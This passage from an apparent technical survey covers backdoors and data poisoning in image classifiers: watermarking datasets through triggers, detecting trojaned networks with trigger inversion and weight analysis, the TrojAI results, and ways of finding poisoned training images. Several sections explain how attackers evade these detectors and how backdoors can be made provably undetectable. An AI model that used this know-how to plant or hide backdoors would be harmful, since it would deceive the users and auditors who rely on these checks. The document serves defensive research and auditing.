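The resulting p-value is harder to interpret. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, object that nobody has proved that the response of a model not trained on the marked images will stay below the chosen threshold. The t-test treats the images as the random sample, so it can show that one model responds to the trigger, but not how often unrelated models would do so. As described earlier, some patterns sway classifiers that were not trained on them. Sablayrolles and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried a faint noise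 pattern as a trigger on ImageNet, because any similar noise also activated it.

An owner could also search for a pattern that happens to sway a competitor's model and then claim to have planted it. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) examines such counterfeit marks. As a precaution, an owner can publish a timestamped cryptographic hash of the secret before release, which *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) describes for marks in models. When the owner later reveals the secret, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

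Backdoors remain among the most effective marks. *SoK: Dataset Copyright Auditing in Machine Learning Systems* (2024) compared several methods with 10% of the data marked, and those based on a backdoor with a fixed target class were the most accurate. When the researchers trained the model further on clean data, tried to remove the trigger or disturbed the model's outputs, two of the backdoor methods lost at most about 11% of their accuracy, but another lost up to 41%.

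### Marks that do not leave a weakness

Anyone who learns the trigger for a data owner's backdoor can cause errors in every model trained on the collection, including models trained with permission. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Domain Watermark* that ownership checks based on backdoors can never be truly harmless, because the evidence consists of mistakes on images that a normal model would classify correctly.

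This objection also applies to marks that keep the true labels. *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (2023) proposes marking about 1% of the data without false labels, and *X-Mark* (2026) adapts the idea to medical images, but both still test whether the model misclassifies images that contain the trigger. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) reduces the danger by spreading the wrong answers over many classes, so that nobody can use the trigger to force a particular one. The model still makes mistakes, though, and it is dangerous for a car to misread a stop sign, whichever wrong class it chooses.

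Guo, Li and colleagues instead look for correct answers that a normal model would not give. They search for an image style that ordinary classifiers often get wrong, then slightly alter some training images so that a network trained on them learns to classify images in that style correctly. The owner tests whether the suspect model does unusually well on images in the secret style. Someone who discovers the style can't use it to cause errors that an ordinary model wouldn't make.

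Data taggants, the method of Bouaziz and colleagues, test a model with images of random pixels instead of ordinary images. The owner generates several of these images, called "keys", and gives each a randomly chosen label. For each key, the owner slightly alters real images with the same label so that training on them pushes the model's weights in the same direction as training on the key would. A model trained on the collection should give the keys their assigned labels, even though the keys were not in the training set.

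Because the labels are random, the chance of a false accusation is easy to calculate. With 1,000 classes, an unrelated model has a 1% chance of including a key's label among its ten most likely classes. The chance of this happening for at least nine of ten keys is about 10⁻¹⁷. When 0.1% of ImageNet carried the marks, the suspect models matched 87.5% of the keys on average, with no measurable loss of accuracy. At 0.01%, they matched only 5%.

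These results depend on the owner correctly guessing the suspect model's type of network. When the owner prepared the marks with a convolutional network and the suspect model was a vision transformer, or the reverse, the suspect model typically matched about one key in ten. An unrelated model has almost a 10% chance of matching at least one key, so such a result would be weak evidence against any single model.

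### Provable marks for poisoned images

*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) describes a mark that lets owners who poison their own data for protection warn authorised users. With a secret key, a user can tell with high probability which images carry the mark. This guarantee covers only the images, so recognising a marked image does not prove that anyone trained a model on it.

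The method treats an image as d numbers between 0 and 1, and the watermark changes q of them by at most ε_w each. The detector multiplies each number in the image by the corresponding number in a key of length d, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. In "post-poisoning" watermarking, a third party adds the watermark to images that are already poisoned. In "poisoning-concurrent" watermarking, the owner adds both the poison and the watermark, using different pixel values for each.

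A key made of random signs gives a rough estimate of how long the mark must be. If the mark follows the signs, it adds q·ε_w to the sum. The rest of the sum behaves like random noise, with a typical size of √d if the key covers the whole image, or √q if it covers only the marked values. The mark stands out if q is well above √d/ε_w in the first case and 1/ε_w² in the second. Zhu and colleagues prove that these lengths are sufficient for the two schemes, up to constant factors. Halving the permitted change doubles the required length in the first scheme and quadruples it in the second.

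The second scheme also has an upper limit on q, because the poison cannot use the marked values. The proof that the poison still works requires q to be at most of order √d/ε_p, where ε_p is the largest change the poison may make.

With a permitted change of 16/255, the theorem for the first scheme requires about 30,000 marked values to cover 90% of images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values each. For CIFAR-10 images, it would require about 4,300, more than the 3,072 values each image has. The second scheme would need about 2,600 at either size.

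Much shorter marks worked in the experiments. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack whose success rate was 95% without the mark. The AUC measures how well the key separates marked from unmarked images.

| Marked values (q) | Added afterwards: attack success | Added afterwards: AUC | Added together: attack success | Added together: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
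| 100 | 93% | 0.55 | 91% | 0.93 |
| 500 | 93% | 0.95 | 95% | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 92% | 0.997 | 92% | 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 90% | 1.000 | 22% | 1.000 |
| 3,000 | 90% | 1.000 | 10% | 1.000 |

When the mark takes up 3,000 values, the second scheme leaves only 72 for the poison, so the attack fails. Marks of moderate length work well in both schemes, but the proof does not explain why they do on images this small.

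### Marks meant to make images useless for training

Some owners want to prevent training altogether. Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, put a class-specific mark on every image so that a network would learn the marks as shortcuts and fail on unmarked images.

The experiments used three kinds of mark. The first changed a few randomly chosen pixel values to full brightness, using the same ones for every image in a class. The second was a semi-transparent watermark showing the class number in handwritten digits, with different handwriting on each image. The third brightened or darkened overlapping squares in a fixed arrangement for each class.

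On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on unmodified images reached more than 70% accuracy on clean test images. Training on images with any one type of mark kept accuracy at or below about 40%, even though the first type changed only about 22 of the 3,072 values in an image. On ImageNet, the first two types kept accuracy below 30%, compared with more than 50% after the same training on unmodified images. The network still reached up to 90% accuracy on its marked training images.

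Random noise and heavy random alterations of the training images did not defeat the pixel pattern. The heavy alterations defeated the brightness pattern at its original strength. Evtimov and colleagues suggest making it stronger, but this also makes it easier to see. More seriously, anyone who works out the class patterns could paste them onto images at random, so that they no longer indicate the label.

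The protection also requires marking nearly every image, because a network can still learn the classes from unmarked ones, as in the horse-and-zebra experiment described earlier. If an owner marked half of CIFAR-10's training images, a developer would still have 25,000 clean ones. A photographer who marks only her own pictures in a large web collection therefore cannot stop others from training a good classifier on the rest, though she may reduce what her own pictures contribute.

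Partial marking can still leave shortcuts in the classifier. If the network learns the pattern for "dog" alongside real features of dogs, adding that pattern to a picture of a cat may push the prediction towards "dog". The owner would then have given the model a backdoor for each marked class without preventing the training.

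## Finding a hidden trigger from the trained model alone

Someone who downloads an image classifier or receives one from a contractor may have a few hundred correctly labelled pictures for testing but no access to the training set. Measuring accuracy on these clean pictures does little to reveal a backdoor, and comparing the classifier's outputs with and without the trigger requires knowing what the trigger looks like.

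The most common method is trigger inversion, which searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images of other classes to a given class. Other methods examine the weights, or train a second classifier to tell clean networks from poisoned ones. Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes tests on 19,264 networks, about half of them poisoned.

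### Searching for the smallest pattern

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard method, which compares a network's classes by how much of a picture must change before the network assigns it to each class. In a clean network, getting pictures of every other class classified as "speed limit" normally requires changing large parts of them. If the network has a backdoor to that class, adding the trigger is enough. The smallest pattern that works on all images is therefore no larger than the trigger, which attackers usually keep small.

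The method describes every possible overlay with one formula:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is a clean image and Δ is the pattern, a full-size picture of colours. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the image. Where m is 0, the image stays as it was, and at 0.5 the two mix equally. For a class t, an optimiser then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

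average of L(f(x′), t) + λ·Σm

The first term is the usual loss, averaged over the clean images, but with t as the label for all of them. It is small when the network assigns the altered images to t. The second term adds up the mask's values, so it favours patterns that change few pixels. The search adjusts the weight λ so that the pattern keeps redirecting more than 99% of the images to t.

The procedure resembles training, except that the network's weights stay fixed while the mask and the pattern change. At each step, the gradient shows how a slight change at each pixel would affect the total. The mask can take values between 0 and 1 to allow these slight changes, even though a real sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't. The user doesn't know the target class, so the search runs once for every class. Each run produces a candidate pattern and its size, Σm, which would be 16 for an opaque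 four-by-four-pixel square.

### Comparing the classes

A size of 16 means little by itself, because some networks are easier to sway than others. Wang and colleagues compare it with the sizes for the other classes of the same network, using an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the mask sizes and their median. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. The method flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

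Suppose the searches for ten classes give masks of size 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from it are 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 3, 6, 11 and 79, and their median is 3.5. The denominator is therefore 1.4826 × 3.5, or about 5.2, and the last class scores 79 / 5.2 = 15.2. The class with a mask of 110 scores 2.1 but is not flagged, because an unusually large mask only means the class is hard to reach.

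Most of this difference would be lost with an ordinary standard score. The mask of 20 lowers the mean to 91.7 and raises the standard deviation to about 26, so the class would be only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. With ten classes, no standard score can exceed 2.85, however extreme the value. A single outlier barely changes the median and the MAD.

Wang and colleagues tested six poisoned networks. Four had learned to respond to a white square because 10% to 20% of their training images carried the square and a false label. Other researchers had made the other two by altering a trained face recogniser, using triggers designed to strongly activate particular neurons. In all six, the smallest mask had an index above 3, while the indices for clean versions of the networks were below 2.

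| Network and planted trigger | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask | Overlap of main neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs, white square | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| Faces of 1,283 people, white square | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Faces of 65 people, white square | 576 | 171 | 0.78 |
| Faces of 2,622 people, square | 3,481 | 311 | 0.10 |
| Faces of 2,622 people, text and symbol | 3,598 | 574 | 0.12 |

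The last column compares the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that matter most for each of the two patterns. It shows the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one set.

In the first four networks, the recovered pattern appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the trigger. In the last two, it was much smaller than the trigger, looked different and appeared elsewhere in the image. The trigger in the last row resembled a watermark and covered 7% of the picture. The search found the right class, but the recovered pattern didn't look like a watermark. Trigger inversion is therefore better at identifying the affected class than at showing what the contaminant looks like.

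The threshold of 2 is lenient for networks with many classes, so a single flagged class among hundreds is weak evidence. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of unaffected classes, or 29 out of 1,283, would fall that far below the median. In the poisoned network that recognizes 1,283 people, the method flagged the true target and 23 other classes. It flagged none in the clean version, so the sizes don't follow a normal distribution in every network.

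Scanning can also be slow. For the network that recognizes 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds on one graphics processor, and the whole scan took 5.2 hours. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones cut this to 1.3 hours. A complete scan of the largest networks could take 17 days.

### Triggers that the search misses

The method assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on every image and that few classes are affected. In the traffic-sign network, which uses 32-by-32-pixel images, the index fell below 2 once the white square used as the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the 1,283 faces. This limit depends on how much of an image must change before the network assigns it to an unaffected class.

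A faint trigger can also count as large. Blending a picture into a whole 32-by-32 image at 10% strength gives a mask of size 102, more than six times that of an opaque four-by-four square, even though the square is easier to see. Colour filters and similar effects have the same problem.

Image-specific triggers are even harder to find. The search uses one mask and one pattern for all images, but a trigger that warps each picture changes different pixels in different pictures, so no single overlay reproduces it. Reese and colleagues describe two later methods that relax this assumption. FeatureRE also constrains the network's internal activations, and its developers reported a detection accuracy of 93% across several datasets and attacks, including warping. UNICORN searches for a transformation of the image together with the mask and pattern. Both methods optimise more unknowns, which gives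 the search more freedom to find a change that produces the target label but isn't the planted trigger.

Some backdoors have no trigger. An attacker may only want the network to misclassify a few chosen pictures, as in several of the poisoning experiments described earlier. Zhu, Ning and colleagues point out that trigger inversion misses these attacks because there is no general pattern to recover.

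An attacker can also restrict the trigger to one source class, so that it makes the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs, for instance, but has no effect on other signs. A search that averages over all images will not find such a trigger. Wang and colleagues found one in a digit classifier by searching each pair of classes separately. This multiplies the running time by the number of classes, so the 5.2-hour search of the network that recognizes 1,283 people would take about nine months. They suggest a faster scheme that tests classes in groups, but leave evaluating it to later work.

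If many classes have their own triggers, small masks no longer stand out. In the traffic-sign network, the index became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes were targets. The searches still recovered the triggers, so a person looking at the patterns could have noticed them. When nine squares in different positions led to the same class, a single search found only one of them.

Optimisation can fail even when all the assumptions hold. Gradient descent stops at a pattern that no small change improves, which may not be the smallest pattern that works. In one TrojAI network, the target class still had a larger mask than many other classes after several rounds of optimisation, and stood out only later. K-Arm, a method from the TrojAI programme, gives more optimisation steps to classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, but sometimes picks other classes at random in case the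 early mask sizes were misleading. It reduced scanning time by 62% to 99%. TopoTrigger penalises patterns made of many separate pieces and repeats the search, rewarding patterns that differ from those already found.

For accidental contamination, the requirement that the pattern redirect 99% of images may matter most. The watermark on ImageNet's cartons raised a ResNet-50's average carton probability to only about 7.6%. That is a strong effect for an accidental shortcut, but far too weak to meet the requirement by itself. The optimiser would have to add other carton-like features until nearly every image changed class. The resulting mask might well be as large as those of other classes, so a network that has learned a watermark can still pass this test.

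### Clean networks that look poisoned

The opposite error is to flag a clean network as poisoned because a small pattern happens to work as a trigger. Trigger inversion efficiently finds such unplanted triggers, like the tennis ball described earlier, because it searches for any pattern that lowers the loss.

Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans and attribute them to shortcuts that a network learns from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. They note that an attacker could exploit natural trojans like planted triggers. False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A class that the network recognised badly could also look like a backdoor's target. The testers therefore tried to build networks that were accurate and resistant to small adversarial changes, so that planted triggers would stand out. Ordinary networks aren't built this way,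 so scans of them will probably produce more false alarms than the programme's results suggest.

Ex-Ray tries to separate the two cases by comparing a recovered pattern with the real differences between classes. Suppose the pattern turns cats into dogs. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping the activations of cat and dog images also swaps the predictions. It then finds the corresponding set for cats with and without the pattern. If the two sets overlap strongly, the pattern probably imitates a dog, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy by 25%.

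A natural trojan is a false alarm if the scan is meant to find out whether a supplier sabotaged the network. But a watermark that the network learned by accident is also a natural trojan, and a user who cares about wrong predictions would want to know about it. A filter such as Ex-Ray could discard the watermark if the clean images of the class also carry it, because it would then be one of the differences between the classes. If the clean images lack it, as ImageNet's validation images of cartons do, the filter would be more likely to report it as planted.

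### Signs in the weights

Weight analysis avoids the search altogether and needs no images. A team from the University of California San Diego used a particularly simple version in TrojAI, based on the output layer. In most networks, the activations that enter this layer come from a ReLU function, so none of them is negative and a positive weight can only raise a class's score. The target class c of a backdoor has to win on pictures of dogs, ships and everything else once the trigger is present. As a result, it tends to accumulate positive weights, and the sum of its weights w_cj over all activations j,

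s_c = Σⱼ w_cj

is unusually large. The team applied Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the largest sum and the next by the range of all the sums. For sums of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 11, Q is 8 / 10 = 0.8, above the usual 5% threshold of 0.71 for five values. The normal variation in these sums differs between types of network, so the threshold works best when the tester can calibrate it on similar networks known to be clean or poisoned. The argument also applies only to triggers that work on all classes.

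Other teams trained model-level classifiers, for which each training example is a whole network with the label "clean" or "poisoned". The inputs may be summary statistics of each layer, such as the mean, the largest weight and the singular values of the weight table. They may also be the weights themselves. One team put all the weights of a network into a single list T and used logistic regression to estimate the probability of poisoning:

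p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v·T + b)))

Here v is a list of coefficients and b is a constant, both learned from the example networks. A network has millions of weights and the team had at most a few hundred examples, so a formula using every weight could fit almost any labelling of the examples perfectly. To limit this, the team kept only the 25 weight tables, and then the 1,000 individual weights, that best separated the examples.

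Comparing weights one by one assumes that weights in the same position play the same role in every network. This is roughly true if all the networks started from the same pretrained weights, but not if they started from random weights, because the neurons in a layer can appear in any order without changing what the network computes. Sorting the weights within each table removes the effect of this order, but also loses information about which neurons connect to each other.

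The effect was large for randomly initialized networks from a 2022 competition. The AUC, here the probability that a poisoned network scores higher than a clean one, rose from 0.71 to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits. The networks in each group shared a design and task, which makes the comparison much easier than it would be for an arbitrary downloaded network.

Once trained, these classifiers can assess a network in seconds. But they need many example networks, and their accuracy tends to fall as networks grow, probably because a large network can spread the changes over more weights. The result is also only a probability. Trigger inversion at least gives the user a pattern to add to test images, which can confirm or refute the suspicion. (Tests that judge individual images as they arrive are a separate approach.)

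### Results from TrojAI

NIST ran TrojAI as a series of rounds. For an early image round, the testers pasted artificial traffic signs onto street scenes, then added a coloured polygon as the trigger to some of the images and changed their labels. They trained about half of the networks with the altered images and the rest with clean images. Later rounds added filters that tint the whole image, and triggers that worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. To teach the networks these conditions, the testers also put the polygon on images where it should have no effect and kept the true labels.

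Research teams received some networks and were told which ones had a hidden trigger. They then submitted detection programs, which NIST ran without internet access on networks the teams had not seen. The next table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach. In object detection, the network must also locate the objects in the picture.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
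|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The best entries did well, but scores varied widely. In the February 2021 round, two teams using trigger inversion reached 0.90 and 0.93, while a third reached 0.61.

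The last two rows suggest why weight analysis sometimes did so well. The August 2022 round used one dataset and two network designs, which helps a classifier trained on similar networks. Logistic regression on the weights had an AUC of 0.96 in that round, but only 0.51 to 0.56 in the more varied February 2023 round, hardly better than guessing. The testers also found that poisoned networks were much easier to detect when they were all derived from one public network, because a detector can subtract the original weights and examine the difference.

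Detectors often overfit the networks they were developed on. In the February 2021 round, one team's early entries did very well on the networks with known answers but poorly on the hidden ones. Its next entry improved on the hidden networks but did worse on the known ones. The testers kept another set of networks in reserve to check whether teams were tuning their programs through repeated submissions, and found no sign of it.

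A more serious weakness was that detectors built for one round could do poorly on networks from another. The testers ran detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on the image classifiers from all three. One team's December detectors did well on their own round but poorly on the other two. Another team had detectors that worked on August and December networks, but none of these worked well on February networks. Its February detectors transferred better, and some did well on August networks and reasonably well on December ones. Detectors usually needed substantial redesign to move from images to text.

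This matters to a user who downloads a network, because that network isn't part of any round. Later rounds came closer to the user's situation by supplying fewer example networks, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned.

Alarms also look more reliable in the tests than they would be in practice, because the tests include a larger share of poisoned networks. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned networks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half the networks are poisoned, 90% of its alarms are correct. If one network in a hundred is poisoned, it correctly flags 0.9% of all networks and wrongly flags 9.9%, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. When poisoning is that rare, an alarm justifies examining the suspected class more closely, but not yet accusing the supplier.

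### Margins and unexplained features

Margin-based tests compare output scores and make no assumption about the size or shape of the trigger. The margin of class c is its score minus the highest score of any other class:

margin_c(x) = f_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of f_k(x)

For each class, an optimiser searches for the input with the largest margin, usually starting from random noise. The input doesn't have to be recognisable. If one class reaches a far larger margin than the rest, the network may have learned an extra source of evidence for that class, such as a trigger. But a class with very distinctive natural features can also have a large margin.

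*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) combines the margin with trigger inversion to test versions of CLIP. Companies often adapt CLIP through prompt tuning, which trains only a small additional network and leaves the parts that process images and text unchanged. The added network adjusts the text description of each class to suit the image, and a dishonest contractor can put a backdoor in this network. The trigger then barely changes the image's representation, so tests that examine only that representation find nothing unusual.

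For each class, CLIP-Inspector looks for a faint pattern over the whole image that raises the average margin. No pixel value may change by more than 4/255. The search needs 1,000 unlabelled photographs of unrelated subjects and only 32 optimisation steps. CLIP-Inspector then measures the success rate of the pattern on further photographs and calculates a score for the class:

S(c) = z_success(c) − z_loss(c)

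Each z is the distance from the average over all classes, in standard deviations. A class stands out if its pattern succeeds often and the optimiser found it easily.

The method classified 47 of 50 networks correctly, with an AUC of 0.973. An adapted Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.495, no better than chance. Its penalty on the mask favours a few pixels with extreme values, while the main attack in the study used a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

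The comparison is a fair warning about the older method, but some of the test conditions favoured CLIP-Inspector. The researchers searched 50 candidate classes and made sure that the true target was among them. Someone checking a network with 1,000 classes would have to search them all. The limit of 4/255 also matched the one used in the main attack, though the researchers tested the method on three other attacks as well. The default rule flags a network if its highest score, standardised again, is at least 2. If the scores of 50 unaffected classes followed a normal distribution, the highest would reach that threshold in about two-thirds of clean networks. Jindal and colleagues recommend using networks known to be clean or poisoned to set the threshold when such networks are available.

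Class subspace orthogonalization, another recent method, aims to reduce false alarms from natural features that resemble a trigger. It uses a few clean images to identify the parts of the representation that the network needs to recognise a class. It then adds a penalty to an existing search, such as trigger inversion, whenever the search relies on those parts. Anything the search still finds is more likely to come from a backdoor than from a natural feature of the class.

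*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes contamination by a whole class that is not part of the network's task. For example, the training set for a task with no ship class might contain photographs of ships labeled "truck". The network then learns to classify ships as trucks. The images contain no added pattern, and testing on clean images doesn't expose the problem because none of them shows a ship. The same could happen by accident if someone gives an unfamiliar kind of object the closest available label.

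The researchers tried all 90 combinations of hidden class and target class in CIFAR-10. The hidden images made up 10% of the training set and half of the target class. On average, the networks assigned 93.4% of new images from the hidden class to the target class. Their clean accuracy averaged 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean networks.

To detect this, the optimiser searches for an input z that the network classifies with confidence although its representation resembles none of the known classes. It minimises

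C(z) + β·H(z)

For each known class k, μ_k is the average representation of a few clean images. C(z) is the cosine between the representation of z and μ_k, averaged over the classes, with negative cosines counted as zero. H(z) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is low when the network is confident, and β sets its weight. The search starts from 64 random inputs because a single run can easily get stuck. Among the results that the network classifies confidently, the test takes the one with the lowest C(z) and flags the network if this value is below a threshold. The predicted class of that input is the suspected target.

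| Method | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, ten classes of TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Margin-based test (MM-BD) | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Yang and colleagues count a detection as correct only if the method also names the right target class, so an AUC can fall well below 0.5. They used only ten clean networks for each dataset, so the measured false-alarm rate can change only in steps of 10 percentage points. The ranking on CIFAR-10 is convincing, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

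A version of the search that favours smooth images also produced recognisable hints of the hidden class, such as cross shapes for aeroplanes and triangular sails for ships. These pictures may be more useful than the score to a user without the training data, because they can help the user choose which photographs to collect for a proper test.

### Attacks that escape detection

Each of these tests relies on a side effect of the backdoor, such as an unusually small mask, an unusual weight sum or an unusually large margin. An attacker who knows the test can try to avoid the side effect, and Reese and colleagues report that attackers can evade both trigger inversion and weight analysis this way. Using several different tests makes evasion harder but doesn't rule it out.

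In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their first construction, which works for any classifier, adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the fine details of the input. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature. No efficient program that only submits inputs and reads the outputs can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

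Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the added check. The second construction removes this weakness, but only for models whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution that looks ordinary but contains a secret direction. Even someone with all the weights and the training data would have to solve a mathematical problem with no known efficient method to tell this distribution from the one normally used.

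Both constructions require control over training. Someone who can only add images to a dataset cannot choose the network's design or its random numbers, so the proofs do not show that contaminated images alone can produce an undetectable backdoor. The proofs do apply when a user outsources the training. In that case, no efficient test of the finished network can guarantee that it has no backdoor.

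## Finding contaminated images through the model's responses

Someone who has the training images, or who can check each new image before the classifier uses it, can look for the contaminant in those images. Inspecting them by eye is unreliable. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had true labels and slightly altered content. But a contaminated network has learned to respond to the contaminant, so its activations, loss or predictions may separate contaminated images from clean ones that look the same to a person.

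### Two groups within a class

If an attacker adds a red square to pictures of horses and labels them "dog", the trained network gives the same answer for real dogs and marked horses but relies on different features for each. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) looked for this difference in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They trained a network on the untrusted images and recorded its internal representation of each one. Within each class, they compressed the representations to ten numbers per image and split them into two groups using k-means clustering, which keeps images as close as possible to their group's average.

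K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so Chen and colleagues tested several ways to recognise a poisoned group. The simplest was to compare the groups' sizes. Clean classes split roughly in half, or at worst 70 to 30, while in poisoned classes nearly all the poisoned images ended up in a group of their own. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are, was less reliable because its values overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned image classes and from 0.08 to 0.11 for clean ones.

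The best test, which was also the slowest, leaves out one group of images, trains a new network on the rest and uses it to classify the group. The group counts as poisoned if more of its images get one other label than get their own. The number of images that got their own label, divided by the number that got the most common other label, was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

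On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the model's responses sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On traffic signs with 15% or 33% of one class poisoned, it made no mistakes. All these attacks used false labels. The retraining test would probably miss watermarked cartons with true labels, even if clustering had isolated them perfectly, because a network trained without them can often still recognise a carton.

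### The direction of greatest variance

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each image a score instead. Their method takes the representations of one class, subtracts the class average μ from each, and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. An image x with representation φ(x) then gets the score

score(x) = ((φ(x) − μ)·v)²

The method removes the images with the highest scores from each class and trains the network again.

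This works if the contaminated images themselves create the direction of greatest variance. Suppose a share e of a class lies at a distance D from the rest in one direction. The class average shifts towards them by eD, so the clean images lie eD from it on average and the contaminated ones (1 − e)D. The displacement therefore adds a variance of

(1 − e)·(eD)² + e·((1 − e)D)² = e(1 − e)D²

The table's unit is the natural standard deviation in that direction, so the natural variance is 1. The last column gives the distance, √(6/e) standard deviations, at which a theorem by Tran and colleagues guarantees separation.

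| Contaminated share of the class | Added variance if D = 10 | Distance required by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 77 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 24 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 11 |
| 10% | 9.00 | 8 |

When 5% of the class is contaminated, the contaminated images lie 9.5 standard deviations from the average and score around 90, while clean images score little more than 1 on average. At 0.1%, the contaminated images increase the variance by only a tenth. Natural variation is rarely equal in all directions, and if pose or background produces twice as much variance in some other direction, v will point that way and the method will remove unusual clean images. With D at 10, contaminated images would have to make up about 1% of the class to outweigh that variance.

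Contamination can therefore affect the network even when it is too rare to stand out. Yang and colleagues found measurable effects from three marked digits, about 0.05% of a class. Those three images would have to lie about 45 standard deviations from the others to double the variance. K-means has a similar limit because it splits the images to minimize the variance within groups. Cutting a bell-shaped cloud through the middle reduces that variance by about 0.64. If the contaminated images lie 10 standard deviations from the others (D = 10) and make up less than about 0.6% of the class, separating them reduces it by less.

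The theorem also allows many false alarms. It guarantees a threshold with less than a share e of the clean images above it and less than a share e of the contaminated images below it. In a class with 5% contamination, almost as many clean images as contaminated ones could be above the threshold.

Measurements on CIFAR-10 matched the theory well. Tran and colleagues added marked planes to the bird class and compared the largest singular values, which measure the spread in the widest directions, before and after. The top two were 1,194 and 1,116 before the planes were added, and the top three were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130 afterwards. The planes evidently added a new widest direction and hardly changed the natural ones.

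The main experiments used 250 or 500 poisoned images from one class, each with a false label and a mark as small as one pixel. In the 16 highlighted cases, the attack success rate was between 74% and 99.9% before removal. One round of removal left no poisoned images in nine cases and 57 of 250 in the worst case. After retraining, the success rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's in every case, so the removal does not have to be complete.

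The user has to guess how many images are poisoned. Because the target class is unknown, the method removes one and a half times that number from every class. For a guess of 250, it removes 3,750 images from CIFAR-10, at least 3,500 of them clean. Accuracy still stayed between 92% and 93%. The method also assumes that the contaminated images are a minority of their class. If more than half of the class carries a watermark, the average lies closer to the marked images, and the unmarked ones get the highest scores.

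### Weaker results in later tests

Guo and colleagues note that clustering separates images poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10. Khaddaj and colleagues tested activation clustering and spectral signatures against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Four of the attacks used false labels. Without a defence, the networks correctly classified between 11% and 50% of images with the trigger. Activation clustering hardly changed these figures. Spectral signatures helped against two attacks that contaminated 1.5% of the training set, raising the figures from 20% to 31% and from 50% to 78%, but had almost no effect on two attacks that contaminated 5%.

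These results are much worse than the original ones, possibly because of which classes the poisoned images came from. Tran and colleagues took theirs from a single class and Chen and colleagues from at most three, so the images differed from the target class in their original content as well as in the trigger. When an attacker adds the trigger to images from every class, the trigger is all those images have in common.

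Spectral signatures did better against the four attacks with true labels, raising the figures from 42–76% to 72–86%. SPECTRE, a later method, first rescales the representations to reduce the influence of directions with large natural variance. This should help with the problem described above, but in the six tests with reported results it changed the share of correct answers by less than 10 percentage points.

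### Loss during training

A frequent trigger is easy to learn, so images that carry it often reach a low loss early in training. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which Yige Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses this to isolate suspicious images. It trains the network briefly and sets aside the small share of images with the lowest loss. To keep easily learned clean images out of this group, it reverses the training step for any image whose loss falls below a set threshold. The loss of clean images then stays near the threshold, while the loss of images with a strong trigger tends to fall further.

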